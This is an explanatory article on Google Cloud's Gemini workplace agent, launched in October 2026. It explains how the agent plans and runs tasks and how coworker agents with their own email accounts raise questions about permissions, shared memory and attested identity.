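# Google Cloud's Gemini agent for the workplace and its email address (October 2026)

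## What did Google Cloud announce in October 2026?

On 8 October 2026, Google Cloud, which sells Google's computing services and software to organisations, announced the Gemini agent, an artificial intelligence (AI) system for office work. An employee gives the agent an objective, such as preparing a briefing for tomorrow's meeting, and the agent works out the steps and carries them out across the company's email, documents and other software. At launch, Google offered it only as a private preview, a pre-release stage limited to customers the vendor selects.

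The Gemini agent is a general agent that each employee uses for their own work. From it, a company can create coworker agents, which are persistent and have standing roles. The email addresses belong to these coworker agents, although some early coverage suggested that the general agent had its own.

### Agents and chatbots

Both chatbots and agents rest on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. A person types a question into a chatbot, the model answers, and whatever has to happen next is up to the person. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a mailbox, a file store or a place to run code, and it plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal. The result of each action goes back to the model, which picks the next one. (The line is not a sharp one, since many chatbots can now search the web or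 open a file before they answer.)

Sood (2026), in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work*, illustrates the difference with a worker preparing for an important meeting. Google's existing AI features can summarise a long email thread, help draft a document or pull information from a spreadsheet, but the worker still has to search the mailbox, find the right files, check the latest figures and put everything together. An agent does all of this when the worker asks for a briefing.

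For several months before October, Google had been describing AI that does work for people. After Google Cloud Next, the division's yearly conference, Talbott (2026), in *7 highlights from Google Cloud Next ‘26*, described an agent as AI that can "actually do the work for you". At the same conference, in April, Google introduced Workspace Intelligence, a set of AI additions to its office software. Kim (2026), in *Introducing Workspace Intelligence*, argued that people lose hours hunting for a chart in an email or a decision in a chat thread before they start on a task. SiliconANGLE's *With Workspace Intelligence, Google’s productivity suite gets more AI smarts* (2026) reported that Kim contrasted a passive assistant, which waits for a prompt, with "agentic work". Sood points to an existing agent, Gemini Spark, which Google introduced earlier in 2026 to complete tasks across its office software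 and the web. In October, Google added a single agent for companies, with the option of creating coworkers from it.

### Google Workspace and Gemini Enterprise

Google Workspace is Google's office suite for organisations. It includes Gmail for email, Calendar, Drive for storing files, Docs for text, Sheets for spreadsheets, Slides for presentations and Chat for messages, as well as business email addresses and video calls. If a company uses Workspace, much of what an office agent would need to read is therefore already there.

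The Gemini agent comes through Gemini Enterprise, Google Cloud's paid AI product for companies, which has an app where employees work with AI agents. Google Cloud says the app includes an editor named Canvas and shared workspaces named Projects, where teams and agents work on the same material. The app also connects to agents and data sources from other firms and to Microsoft 365, so companies whose staff use Word and Excel could be customers too.

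Google uses the name "Gemini" for its family of AI models, the chatbot that anyone can use with a personal account, and the new workplace agent, so only context shows which one a sentence about "Gemini" refers to. In *Gemini at Work 2026*, the written version of his keynote, Google Cloud's chief executive, Kurian (2026), calls the new product "the Gemini agent" in the title but simply "Gemini" in the list of announcements. CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* also gives the agent's name as Gemini.

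### The launch

Google presented the agent at its annual Gemini at Work event, held in 2026 at Hangar One on Moffett Federal Airfield in Mountain View, California. Entry was free. On the event page, *Gemini at Work 2026*, Google Cloud advertised the day as "all about agents". It scheduled doors to open at 9 am Pacific time and Thomas Kurian's keynote to start at 10:30, followed by an optional workshop on building, testing and deploying agents.

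*Google Cloud announces 'Gemini agent' as ‘universal agent for work’* (Li, 2026) and *Google Cloud introduces Gemini agent to change enterprise work* (Dotson, 2026) both appeared at 5 am Pacific, five and a half hours before Kurian was due on stage for the keynote, and Dotson's article already quoted him. The CBS News report describes the keynote in the past tense, but its time stamp is 9:21 am Pacific, over an hour before the scheduled start. These first reports almost certainly drew on material that Google had handed out beforehand. This is ordinary practice for a product launch, but it means that several articles with the same description of the agent amount to one source for it.

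Kurian's post lists five announcements.

The first is the agent itself, "a single, universal agent for work". It answers questions, does knowledge work (the reading, writing and calculating that fill most office jobs), makes images and other media, and writes and runs code. Kurian's slogan, which both Li and Dotson quote, is that users should give it "objectives, not instructions", meaning that they describe the outcome they want and come back to finished work. In Dotson's article, Kurian says that to work this way an agent must be connected to the employee's workflows, the company's controls and its systems of record (the databases that hold the official version of information such as customer accounts or orders). Without that access, an agent could still write a decent memo, but it could not find out which customers are behind on their payments.

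Employees see a single agent, but according to Dotson, it runs each job on a model suited to the work, from the small, fast Gemini Flash to the larger Argon, and customers can also use Claude models from Anthropic, a Google competitor. The agent can also start sub-agents that each handle one part of a task.

Second, Google put the agent inside Workspace. Kurian says it works directly in Gmail, Drive, Docs, Slides, Sheets, Chat and Calendar, with the same memory, skills and controls everywhere. A skill is a reusable package of instructions and knowledge that teaches the agent one kind of task. If the design works as Kurian describes, an employee who explains the house style for reports while writing in Docs should not have to explain it again in Gmail. Li writes that people can also reach the agent through the Gemini Enterprise app and services from other companies, and Dotson adds Slack,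 Microsoft 365 and the command line, where programmers type text commands. Sood notes that because everything runs in Google's cloud, a worker can start a task on a laptop and continue it on a phone without explaining the background again.

The third announcement is a set of skills for data analysis, data engineering (moving data between systems and making it usable) and machine learning. Kurian aims them at both technical teams and ordinary business users, who would ask a question in plain language and have a usable answer within minutes. For example, a sales manager could ask why returns rose in March without waiting for an analyst to write a database query. An analyst could read the query behind the answer and spot that it counted some orders twice, but the sales manager probably couldn't, and the wrong figure would look no different from a correct one.

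The fourth item is a set of additions for financial services and law. Kurian describes them as tools, skills, knowledge and connectors (links through which the agent reads or acts in another system). A bank or legal department would therefore use the same general agent as everyone else, with these additions for its field.

The last item on the list is security and governance, which covers protecting the agent and the data it handles, and the rules and records a company uses to control what the agent does. Google Cloud had already described the Gemini Enterprise app as including governance, "granular control" and observability (the ability to see what agents are doing) from the first day. These controls matter more for an agent that may work unattended inside company systems than for a chatbot, whose mistakes mostly have no effect until a person acts on them.

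### One general agent, many possible coworkers

Dotson gives the clearest launch-day account of how the general agent differs from the coworker agents. The general agent keeps one set of memories, context and personal settings across every channel where an employee uses it, and its sub-agents share them. It can also "spin out" coworker agents, each with its own identity, field of expertise, lasting storage and email address. The address ends in @agents.company.com, where "company.com" stands for the customer's own domain. A coworker agent has access only to the context that the user or other team members give it.

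At an imaginary travel company with 300 employees, everyone could use the general agent for their own mail, files and meetings without adding a new address to the company's email system. If the accounts team wants an agent to deal with supplier invoices all year round, the team creates a coworker agent, gives it the documents it needs, and writes to it at an address such as invoices@agents.company.com. If the marketing team wants one for trade fairs, that is a second coworker with a second address. The company then has two coworkers but still one Gemini agent in Google's sense of the phrase, and it could create more coworkers.

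Press coverage almost immediately blurred which agents get an email address. In the headline of *Google reveals Gemini Agents*, Hale (2026) describes "Gemini Agents", in the plural, as "a single universal agent for work" that will get "their own Gmail account". A reader could fairly conclude that every Gemini agent comes with a mailbox. "Gmail account" also suggests a private user's address, whereas the format that Dotson reports is under the employer's domain. Sood's wording conflates sub-agents with coworkers. After explaining that the agent can bring in specialised sub-agents for different parts of a task, Sood writes that businesses can give "these AI coworkers" their own identities and email addresses. According to Dotson, a sub-agent helps with one part of a job and draws on the memory of the agent that started it, while a coworker keeps its own storage and has only the information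 people have chosen to share with it.

The general agent and its coworkers are easy to confuse because they are one product under one name. A manager who reads that "the agent has an email address" may expect a new account for every member of staff, or may not realize that each coworker is a new account that somebody in the company has to look after.

### Status on launch day

On 8 October only business customers in the private preview could use the agent. People with personal Gemini accounts could not, and Sood reported that Google had not said whether it planned to offer them the agent later. LeMagIT's *Gemini Agent* (2026), from the French trade publication, called the preview a "private beta". Some of the launch wording can mislead readers about who had access. Li used "available" to describe where the agent appears, which is in the Gemini Enterprise app, Workspace and other services.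 Kurian used the present tense (the agent "answers your questions"), although most of Google's customers could not yet use it.

Because the agent was in private preview, reviewers could not test it unless Google let them in. Nearly everything the public learned on the first day about what the agent does therefore came from Kurian's keynote and post and from Google's product and event pages. These are good sources for what Google intends to sell and how it wants the product to work, but weak ones for how often the agent gets a task right, since Google benefits if it looks reliable.

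Remarks from industry analysts, who advise companies on what software to buy, can also help in judging Google's strategy and market position, but they can't replace testing the product.

Most press reports repeated Google's description, and the better ones attributed it to the company. CBS News, for example, put "company says" in its headline. Reporters also added context that Google had less reason to emphasize. The News International's *Google Cloud introduces Gemini agent for work* (2026) noted that two competitors had released agents before Google. In September OpenAI had launched its always-on agents, named dots, and Meta had released Muse, a personal agent that can shop, book travel and send emails. LeMagIT disputed Kurian's claim that Google's approach differs from that of its competitors, writing that on paper they do the same thing. On reliability, Sood wrote only that it remained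 to be seen how well the agent would handle complicated tasks in practice.

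## How does the Gemini agent carry out a task?

In Google's launch example, as Li relays it, a manager emails an employee to ask for the latest on a project. Suppose this happens at the travel company with 300 employees. The employee runs the project to replace the company's booking site, and the manager wants an update before a meeting on Thursday. The team tracks its tasks in Jira, discusses problems in Slack, keeps the budget in a Google Sheet and stores the results of test bookings in BigQuery, Google's database for analysing large amounts of data. On Tuesday afternoon the employee asks the agent for a one-page update by Wednesday evening.

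Google has described most of the components this job would need. How they fit together is partly inferred from how AI agents generally work, and the table marks what Google has described and what is inferred.

| Step in the example | Component | Described by Google | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee asks for the update | Objective | Users state an outcome and come back to finished work | |
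| The agent works out the steps | Planning | The agent handles the steps itself | It writes a plan and revises it as results come in |
| It divides up the reading | Sub-agents | They share the main agent's memory | When it starts one, and how it combines the results |
| It finds the project's records | Connectors | Links to Jira, Slack, Workspace, BigQuery and others | Where it looks first, and how much it reads |
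| It recalls what this manager likes | Memory | One memory for every channel | How the software picks the relevant notes |
| It follows the house format | Skills | A built-in library and a company registry | When it loads a skill |
| It calculates delays and spending | Code | The agent writes and runs code | The code runs in an isolated space |
| It carries on overnight | Cloud execution | Work continues in the cloud, for days if necessary | How it saves its progress |
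| Software picks a model | Model routing | Flash, Argon or Claude, according to the job | Whether one job can use several models |
| The employee checks the draft | Review | An inbox for approvals | The agent waits before it sends anything |

### Planning and sub-agents

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs other software to carry out actions. That software gives the model the objective, some background and a list of the tools it may use. The model replies with text for the user or with a request to use a tool, for instance to search Jira for unfinished tasks labelled "booking site". The software runs the search and adds the results to what the model reads next. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or something blocks it, such as a missing permission.

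For a long job, the model usually starts by writing a plan. Here it might plan to find the original schedule, list the open tasks, check the budget, look at the test bookings and draft the page. If Jira then shows that work on the payment page has been "blocked" for nine days, with no reason given, the agent can add a step and search Slack for the reason. An office script that follows the same steps every time would have just copied "blocked" into the update.

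But the employee never listed the steps, so they can't assume the agent took all the sensible ones. If it skipped the budget sheet, the update might still read well.

Sub-agents let several parts of the plan go ahead at once. One could read the Slack discussions while another checks the budget and a third examines the test bookings. The main agent has to wait for all of them to finish before it can write the page. Google Cloud offers developers a kit for building agents as networks of sub-agents, coordinated by a graph (a map of which piece of work depends on which). Google may well have built the Gemini agent the same way, although the kit doesn't prove it.

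Besides speeding up the work, sub-agents save space in the main agent's context window, which is the maximum amount of text a model can take in at one time. Models tend to work less well when the window is full of irrelevant material. Three months of Slack messages could fill much of it, but a sub-agent can read them all and give the main agent a half-page summary.

But a half-page summary leaves things out. Suppose the payment supplier wrote that the fix would arrive on the 20th if the company signed the new contract by Friday. If a sub-agent shortens this to "fix due on the 20th", the main agent, which never saw the original message, will give the manager the date without the condition.

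### Connectors

The example needs connectors for Jira, Slack, Workspace and BigQuery, all of which Dotson lists. For communication and documents, the list also includes Microsoft Office, Teams and Confluence, where companies keep internal reference pages. Software teams can connect Git, which tracks changes to code. The list also has Salesforce, which holds customer records, and ServiceNow, which handles requests to departments such as IT. The other databases are Databricks, Postgres and Snowflake. The agent can also use files on an employee's desktop.

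A connector translates the agent's request into a form the other system accepts, and translates the answer back. Companies used to write a separate connector for each pair of systems. Many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard from Anthropic. The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* explains that MCP covers how an agent connects to tools and data, while another standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), covers how agents communicate across companies and platforms. Google adopted MCP across its own services in December 2025, and BigQuery was among the first to get a connection that Google runs itself.

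The Gemini agent could therefore reach the test bookings through MCP. It would send BigQuery a query, such as a count of failed payments per day since 1 September, and get back a small table, so it would not need to read millions of booking records. The agent would need A2A only to communicate with another company's agent, for example to request a delivery date from the payment supplier's agent. The Next Web reports that Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow already run A2A in their live systems. The current version of A2A lets an agent present a signed description of itself, so that the other side can check which internet domain it comes from.

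Some connectors only read, while others can also make changes. To write the update, the agent has to read from four systems and save a draft in Gmail. It has no need to move deadlines in Jira, and a careful company would not let it do so for this job. (The permissions also depend on whose account the agent uses, which is different for a coworker agent.)

Even with every connector in place, the agent has to work out which records matter. The manager's email may say only "the new site", a phrase that also appears in messages about a new office. Google addresses this with Workspace Intelligence, which it describes as a "cohesive knowledge graph" made from a company's emails, chats and files (quoted in Reynar, 2026, *Google's company memory is personal*). A knowledge graph stores the links between things, such as which employee leads a project, which sheet holds its budget and which manager approves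 the spending. With those links, software can work out that "the new site" in a message from the manager to the project's leader almost certainly means the booking site.

Reynar writes that Workspace Intelligence reads from Docs, Slides, Gmail, Sheets, Chat and Drive, and connects to Jira, Asana (another program for tracking work) and Salesforce. He does not list Slack or BigQuery, so the agent in the example would probably have to search them separately.

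A search can also find the wrong version of a file from the right project. If Drive contains two budget sheets with "final" in their names, the graph may link both to the booking site. A colleague would know that the finance director rejected one of them in a meeting, but the agent can get that information only if somebody wrote it down where the agent can read it.

### Memory

*Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) defines memory as storage that lets an agent keep facts, preferences and past actions between sessions, whereas the context window resets each session. Without memory, the employee would have to tell the agent each time that this manager wants the financial figures first and dislikes bullet points.

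In the usual method, software saves notes outside the model, looks for the relevant ones when a new task starts, and adds them to the text that the model reads. The model itself does not change. Dotson writes that Google's system learns from every question. It probably does so by saving something similar, since retraining a large model after each question would be slow and very expensive.

People who build agents commonly distinguish four kinds of memory, with names borrowed from psychology:

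- Working memory is whatever the model has in its context window at the moment, such as the manager's email and the Jira results.
- Episodic memory is a record of past events. The agent might retrieve the previous update, and the manager's complaint that it left out the costs.
- Semantic memory holds facts, for example that the project's budget is €400,000 or that the payment supplier is in Lisbon.
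- Procedural memory is knowledge of how to do something, and a skill is a good example.

Google need not have divided its own storage this way, and Dotson mentions only the single set of memories that the agent uses everywhere.

Gemini Enterprise had a feature named Memory before the Gemini agent arrived, and its documentation is more specific. Reynar reports that Memory learns from a person's past conversations with Gemini and from connected sources such as mail, calendar and documents. People can save a fact by starting a prompt with "Remember that" and can ask Gemini to forget one. Memory is on unless an administrator turns it off for the whole company.

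Google calls this memory "personal", and Reynar objects that teams also need a record of what they have decided. If the employee tells Gemini that the launch has moved from January to March, the new date goes into the employee's own memory. A colleague who later asks Gemini about the launch may still get January, because that is the date in the project plan. Reynar's company sells a product for teams, so he has a commercial reason to point this out, but the problem is real if memory works as the documentation describes. Gemini Enterprise has a partial remedy in Projects, where a team can collect files and notes on one topic, but somebody still has to add the new date to the notes.

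There is some evidence that memory improves results. According to Rijo, it raised the score by 39% on an internal agent test that Anthropic ran on its own technology. That result shows that memory can make a large difference, but not how much Google's version helps.

### Skills

Memory could record that this manager wants costs first. A skill would contain the travel company's general instructions for writing project updates: which headings to use, how to show a delay, where to find the approved budget, and what to leave out if the update goes to someone outside the company.

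The agent comes with a library of skills from Google, and Dotson writes that customers can add their own and publish them in a shared company registry. If the head of the project office writes the update format as a skill, everyone's agent can use it, and any change to the format only has to be made once. Mistakes are shared too, so a skill that points to last year's exchange rates will put wrong figures into every update until somebody notices.

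A large company might have hundreds of skills, and their full text would take up much of the context window. Agents that use skills therefore generally show the model only each skill's name and a short description, and load the rest when a task calls for it. If a description is as vague as "formatting guide", the model may not load the skill when an employee asks for a project update, and the employee will get a page in a generic format with no sign that a better one existed.

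### Writing and running code

Language models can make mistakes when they do arithmetic in text, especially with long columns of numbers. An agent that can write and run code can avoid these mistakes by using the model to decide what to calculate and a program to do the calculation.

In the example, Jira might return 84 tasks, each with a planned and an actual finish date. The agent writes a short program that subtracts the planned date from the actual one, picks out the late tasks and calculates the average delay. It could use a second program to draw a chart of spending against the budget. If the code crashes, the agent reads the error message, corrects the code and runs it again.

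Some mistakes produce no error message. For example, the schedule may count working days while the program the model wrote counts calendar days. The program then counts a task due on a Friday and finished the following Monday as three days late instead of one, which makes the average delay too high.

Nobody has checked the code an agent has just written, so developers normally run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that keeps a faulty program from damaging other systems. Google would have good reason to do the same with the Gemini agent.

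The user may also want the code itself. Instead of a one-page update, the employee could ask for a small web page that shows the number of open tasks and refreshes every morning.

### Working in the background

When the employee closes the laptop at six on Tuesday, the agent keeps working, because the work runs on Google's computers and the laptop only displays the conversation. Guyot (2026), in *Google donne une adresse e-mail et un agenda à Gemini*, also reports that the agent can continue its tasks in the cloud and that Google wants to give it jobs lasting several days.

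Agent Runtime, the part of Google Cloud's agent platform that keeps agents running, allows them to run continuously for up to seven days. Google Cloud's examples are a week-long series of sales messages and a multi-stage onboarding process. Google Cloud built the Gemini Enterprise app on the same platform, so the Gemini agent may well have a similar limit, but this is an inference.

An agent that works for days must be able to stop and resume. Google Cloud describes agents that "maintain state for days at a time". State means a record of the job's progress, such as which steps the agent has finished, what it found and what it is waiting for. If the agent asks the finance team for a missing invoice on Tuesday evening, the software can store the state and restart the model when the answer arrives, so the model doesn't have to run all night.

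Facts can change while the agent is working on a long job, which is rarely a problem with a chatbot's quick answers. For example, the agent may read the budget on Tuesday, and the finance team may correct it on Wednesday before the agent finishes. Unless the agent checks the budget again, the manager's update will contain the old figure. The employee could ask for a date beside each figure, or put that rule in a skill, so that the manager can at least see when a figure is old.

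Files stored only on the employee's laptop, such as a local spreadsheet, are another weak point, because the agent presumably has to read them before the laptop goes to sleep. Files in Drive don't have this problem.

The employee can follow the job from a phone or anywhere else the agent is available. Employees can use the agent in Slack and Microsoft 365, and the agent can separately reach both through connectors. For example, an employee can write to the agent in Slack about a budget in Sheets, or write to it in Gmail and have it search Slack. The command line will matter mostly to programmers, who could ask for a summary of a project's code without leaving the window where they are working on it.

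### Which model does the work?

The agent sends simple jobs to the small Flash model and long ones to Argon. MediaPost's *Google Launches AI Agent For Enterprise Workflows* (2026) gives controlling costs as one reason for matching each task to a suitable model.

Routing simple jobs to a small model could save money. Suppose, using invented prices, that a job costs 1 unit on the small model and 10 on the large one, and that 70 out of 100 jobs are simple. Running all 100 on the large model costs 1,000 units. Running the simple jobs on the small model costs 70 units and the rest on the large model costs 300, for a total of 370, or 63% less.

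The router will sometimes misjudge a job and send a hard one to the small model. If somebody notices the poor result, the company pays for a second attempt on the large model, and the job costs 11 units instead of 10. If nobody notices, the company saves 9 units, but the manager gets a bad update. Routing is therefore a safe way to save money only where someone is likely to spot a failure.

Either Flash or Argon might handle the booking-site update. A router that judged the request by its wording might choose Flash, because "write an update" sounds simple. But the job involves four systems, some code and much judgement about what to leave out, which suggests Argon. A system could also use both, with Flash sorting the Slack messages and Argon writing the final draft. Many agents divide work like this, but Dotson refers only to a model for each "job", which could mean the whole update or one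 part of it.

Claude is already an option, and Dotson writes that other companies' models, including open ones, will be added. Administrators can limit which models are available. For example, a company that has approved only Google's models for its customer records could remove Claude.

Google offers Claude, a competitor's model, inside its main product for office work partly because Google Cloud sells computing and software as well as models. Some customers already prefer Claude, perhaps because their programmers are used to it. If the Gemini agent worked only with Gemini models, those customers might buy an agent from another company, and Google would lose the subscription along with the model fees. Google has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which uses Google's chips, so Google still gains something when a customer picks Claude.

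Support for other companies' models and tools was already a core message at Google Cloud Next 2026, according to TechRadar's *The connective tissue between your data, your people and your goals*. A choice of models gives buyers some protection if Google's fall behind.

The choice of model does less to keep a customer independent of Google. After a year with the Gemini agent, the travel company might have sixty skills in its registry, connectors to a dozen systems, and a store of memories for each of its 300 employees. It would keep all of that if it switched from Argon to Claude, but could have to rebuild much of it if it switched to another company's agent. Google has less reason to care which model a customer uses if the customer's accumulated work stays on Google's platform.

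Google also runs the router. Claude is available as an option, but the router may rarely or never send work to it if a customer keeps the default settings.

### Review, and reusing the finished job

On Wednesday afternoon, the agent has a draft. It is safest for the agent to leave the draft in Gmail for the employee to send. An earlier feature in Docs works this way. According to Google Cloud, Gemini uses the document on the screen to draft an email about a project's progress in the user's usual style. It can add information from other sources that the user has selected or an administrator has enabled. The user then reads the draft, adds the recipients and clicks send.

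The Gemini agent does more of the work, so it is less obvious where a person should step in. Kurian's phrase "finished work" could mean a draft or an email that has already been sent. Google Cloud's *Get ready for the agentic era* describes an Inbox for agents in Gemini Enterprise, where people can monitor them, receive alerts and give approvals. An agent could use it to ask for approval before emailing a customer or changing a Salesforce record. The Gemini agent probably uses the same Inbox or something similar.

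The employee did not do the research, so a quick read of the update will catch an awkward sentence or a wrong name but not a budget taken from the rejected sheet. The employee would do better to open the sources for the statements that the manager is likely to act on, which here are the launch date, the amount spent and the reason for the delay. Google Cloud's agent platform also provides "full execution traces", which record each step an agent took. If the employee or someone in IT has access to the trace and time to read it, they could check whether the agent opened the right sheet.

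If the update is good, the employee can ask the agent to turn the job into a skill, which Dotson describes as converting a task into a reusable template. Next month, a short request should be enough to produce the same kind of page. Once the skill is published in the registry, other project leads could use it too.

The template needs an edit before the skill goes into the registry. This update had a paragraph on the payment supplier because the payment page was late, and it went back to 1 September because testing began that day. The agent has only one example to work from, so it may treat both details as part of the format. A colleague who runs the office move would then get a section on payment suppliers, or a column of test results that starts on a date unrelated to the move. Someone who knows the work can remove such details in a few minutes.

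## What changes when an agent has its own email address?

In the booking-site example, the agent worked for one employee and left its draft in that employee's mailbox. A coworker agent has its own mailbox, so several people can give it work and it can keep working while any of them is away. Software reads and acts on the mail sent to a coworker agent's address, whereas people read the mail sent to the shared addresses companies have long had, such as invoices@company.com.

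The mailbox is part of a full Google Workspace account. The account matters more than the address because it determines which files the agent can open and whose name appears on its work.

### What the account contains

Google says a coworker agent receives an email address, a calendar, storage in Drive and an entry in the company directory (Blanco, *Agentes compañeros Gemini*, 2026).

At the travel company, anyone on the team could forward a hotel contract to contracts@agents.company.com and ask for a list of its deadlines. The mailbox would keep the request and the attachment, and would accumulate everything people send to the agent.

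The calendar could list the renewal dates of those contracts so that colleagues can check them without asking. Colleagues could also invite the agent to a meeting, which would give it the agenda and any attached documents.

The agent has its own Drive storage, so it can keep files without relying on one person's account. If it worked through an employee's account, that employee would normally own every file it created.

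Gmail suggests addresses from the directory when somebody starts typing a name. A coworker agent listed there is as easy to find, or to pick by mistake, as a member of staff. An employee who types "con" to reach Connie in payroll could send a salary letter to the contracts agent.

Сизов (2026), in *Google привносить агентний ШІ в Gemini*, a Ukrainian report on the launch, says colleagues can tag the agent, email it, share material with it or add it to a group chat. The report also says the agent has information about people's teams, time zones and calendars, and about who has to approve what. Tagging should work in Chat and in document comments, as it does for people. Docs credits each edit to the account that made it, so the agent's edits should appear under its own name. A lawyer who finds a changed clause could then see that software changed it and restore the earlier version.

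### Delegated access and agent identity

Software can be given access to office data in two ways. With delegated access, an employee signs in and allows a program to act through their account, with their permissions. The program receives a token, a long string of characters that works in place of the password but only for certain services, such as Drive and Calendar. With an agent identity, the program has its own account, and people share files with it as they would with a new colleague.

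Gemini's earlier features in Workspace use delegated access. Google Workspace (2026) wrote in a September notice, "If the user cannot access a document, neither can Gemini." Before Gemini sends an email or schedules a meeting, it also shows the user a preview, which the user can edit and must confirm. The general Gemini agent presumably works through the employee's account too, since it handles that employee's mail and files. A company with coworker agents would therefore have some agents that work through an employee's account and others that have their own email addresses.

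**Permissions.** Delegated access usually gives a program far more permissions than one job needs. Blanco retells a story from dev.to, a site where programmers publish articles, about a product manager who connected a chat plug-in to an entire Drive to prepare a quarterly summary. A few hours later, an engineer asked the plug-in for a weekly summary across teams and received part of a confidential draft about the product manager's salary and bonus. Blanco warns that outsiders cannot verify the story, so it is not evidence of how often this happens, but the mechanism is believable because the draft was in the same account as the files for the summary, and the plug-in could read both.

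Google's rule would not have prevented this leak. The product manager had permission to open the draft, so the plug-in could open it too, and the rule does not cover who reads the answer. Blanco also considers it fragile to rely on a prompt that tells the assistant to ignore private files, because the prompt is then the only barrier. With a coworker agent, the product manager could give the agent's address view-only access to just the project folder. Drive would then block the agent if it tried to open the salary draft.

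That protection depends on people sharing narrowly. After several requests for missing folders, a busy manager may well share the whole department's drive, again giving the agent far more access than it needs. Europa Press' *Google Cloud lanza el Agente Gemini unificado* (2026) reports that an agent's permissions depend on its role and that administrators always approve them. It is unclear whether administrators must also approve when an employee shares another folder with the agent. Sharing a folder with a human colleague takes a few clicks and no approval.

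When a program uses delegated access, Drive and Gmail logs record its actions under the employee's name. The logs may also identify the program, but an investigator has to know to look for that detail. Сизов reports that the new agent's audit log attributes actions to the agent rather than to a person. If a contracts agent deleted a file, for example, an investigator could see that at once. But if three people use the agent, the investigator needs another record to find out who asked for the deletion.

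When an employee leaves, the IT department normally suspends the account, and programs that work through it lose their access. This is good for security, but it also stops any useful job that ran on the account. For example, contract renewal reminders may stop, and the team may notice only after a contract has renewed for another year.

A coworker agent would keep sending the reminders, but the only person who knew why it has access to a certain folder may have left. Each agent needs someone responsible for it, and someone else to take over when that person leaves. When an employee moves from the legal department to marketing, they lose access to the legal files, and so does any program working through their account, but a coworker agent keeps access to everything people have shared with it.

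**Visibility.** Colleagues and customers usually can't tell when software has acted through an employee's account. If the general agent sends an email for the hotel buyer, the message comes from the buyer's address, and the hotel will assume the buyer wrote it. A coworker agent's messages and edits carry the agent's own name.

### A contracts agent with three users

Suppose three people at the travel company share a contracts agent: a lawyer, a buyer who negotiates with hotels, and an accountant who pays them. All three can open the signed contracts. The lawyer and the buyer can open the negotiation notes, which include the highest price the company would pay for a room. Only the lawyer can open the legal advice about a dispute with one hotel chain, and only the accountant can open the payment records.

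The company could set up the agent in three ways. The agent could use the account of whoever is asking, or always use the lawyer's account, because the lawyer connected it. Or it could be a coworker agent with its own account, and the team could share the contracts and notes with it. The table shows who could get information from each set of files by asking the agent, assuming it answers anyone in the team.

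| Files | Who can open them in Drive | Agent uses the asker's account | Agent uses the lawyer's account | Coworker agent with contracts and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contracts | All three | All three | All three | All three |
| Negotiation notes | Lawyer, buyer | Lawyer, buyer | All three | All three |
| Advice on the dispute | Lawyer | Lawyer | All three | Nobody |
| Payment records | Accountant | Accountant | Nobody | Nobody |

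If the agent uses the asker's account, it can't show people files they couldn't already open, but the three people may get different answers to the same question. If the lawyer asks whether there are any problems with the hotel chain, the agent can find the dispute. If the buyer asks, the agent may say it found none, and the buyer may sign another three-year contract with the chain.

If the agent uses the lawyer's account, the setup is the same as in the salary story. The accountant can't open the advice on the dispute but can ask the agent to summarise it. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. A program has more rights than the person using it, and that person gets it to use those rights for them.

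The coworker agent can expose less, because nobody has shared the advice with it, but it has the same problem with the negotiation notes. The accountant could ask it for the highest acceptable room price and get the figure, even though Drive has never let the accountant open the notes. Every file permission would still have worked correctly, because the agent was allowed to read the notes and the accountant only sent a message.

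Google could prevent this by having the software check the asker's permissions before each answer and leave out anything that person could not open. Its promise that coworkers have access only to what people give them covers what information the agent receives, but not who can get that information from it.

Without such a check, the safe rule is to share with a coworker agent only the files that all its users may see, which here means the signed contracts. Adding a fourth user may well shrink that set and can't enlarge it. The company could instead create two coworker agents, one for all three people and another, with access to the notes, for only the lawyer and the buyer, but it would have to manage another account. It would also have to control who can write to each agent. Otherwise, if the contracts agent were listed in the directory, it could have 300 users instead of three.

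### Information in the agent's memory

Suppose the team follows the safe rule and shares only the signed contracts. On Monday, the lawyer writes to the agent that the company will end its contract with the Lisbon hotel in March because of the dispute, and asks it to draft the letter. The agent writes the letter and saves a note that the Lisbon contract is ending. On Thursday, the accountant asks which hotels to include in next year's budget. The agent leaves out Lisbon and, when the accountant asks why, says that the lawyer plans to end the contract over a dispute.

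The information came from the lawyer's email and left in a reply to the accountant. The agent opened no file that it should not have, and the Drive log looks normal. A contract attached to an email from the lawyer, a draft in the agent's own Drive or a remark in a group chat could leak the same way.

Google has said that coworker agents have persistent storage, but not how they separate what different people tell them. The trade publication IT Brief Australia describes Agent Memory Bank, a component of Google Cloud's agent platform that keeps users' preferences, earlier decisions and account history. If coworker agents use it or something like it, the lawyer's decision about Lisbon is the kind of thing it would keep.

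The general agent should have less of this problem, because its memory belongs to one employee. It would not repeat the lawyer's remark to the accountant, who would have to hear about Lisbon from a person. That is safer, but it gives up the main benefit of a shared agent. Google Cloud says its shared Projects turn AI into a "persistent, shared team asset", and a team that wants one probably wants the agent to pass on most of what it has learned.

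A stricter design would label each note with the names of the people in the conversation and retrieve it only for them. This works for a plain fact such as the Lisbon decision, but less well for conclusions. After several conversations about the dispute, the agent might save a general note to avoid contracts longer than two years, and that note could affect its advice to the buyer without mentioning the dispute.

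Before trusting the agent with anything sensitive, a company can run a simple test of whether it carries information between users. One employee tells the agent a harmless invented fact, such as a code name for a hotel that does not exist, and a few days later a colleague asks the agent about it from another account. If the answer includes the code name, the agent carries information between users. If it doesn't, the result is weaker evidence, because a different question might still bring the name up.

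### What an attested identity proves

Anyone can put "Contracts agent" at the top of a message, so a company's systems need a better way to identify the program making a request. Google introduced one in April. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that companies can give each agent a unique cryptographic ID, which the system refers to for every action the agent takes. Kurian said at the time that the IDs would map to "defined authorization policies that are traceable and auditable", meaning written rules about what each agent may do.

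Google Workspace's *Manage Gemini Enterprise agents for Workspace users*, a help page for administrators, identifies the format as a SPIFFE ID. SPIFFE is an open standard for giving running programs names that other systems can check. Systems of this kind generally work as follows, though Google's version may differ in the details:

1. When the agent starts, the platform checks which software is running and where. This check is the attestation.
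2. The platform then issues a certificate, a small digital document with the agent's ID and a public key. The platform signs the certificate. A matching private key stays with the agent's software.
3. When the agent asks for a file, its software uses the private key to prove that the certificate is its own. The other system checks that proof with the public key, and checks the platform's signature on the certificate.
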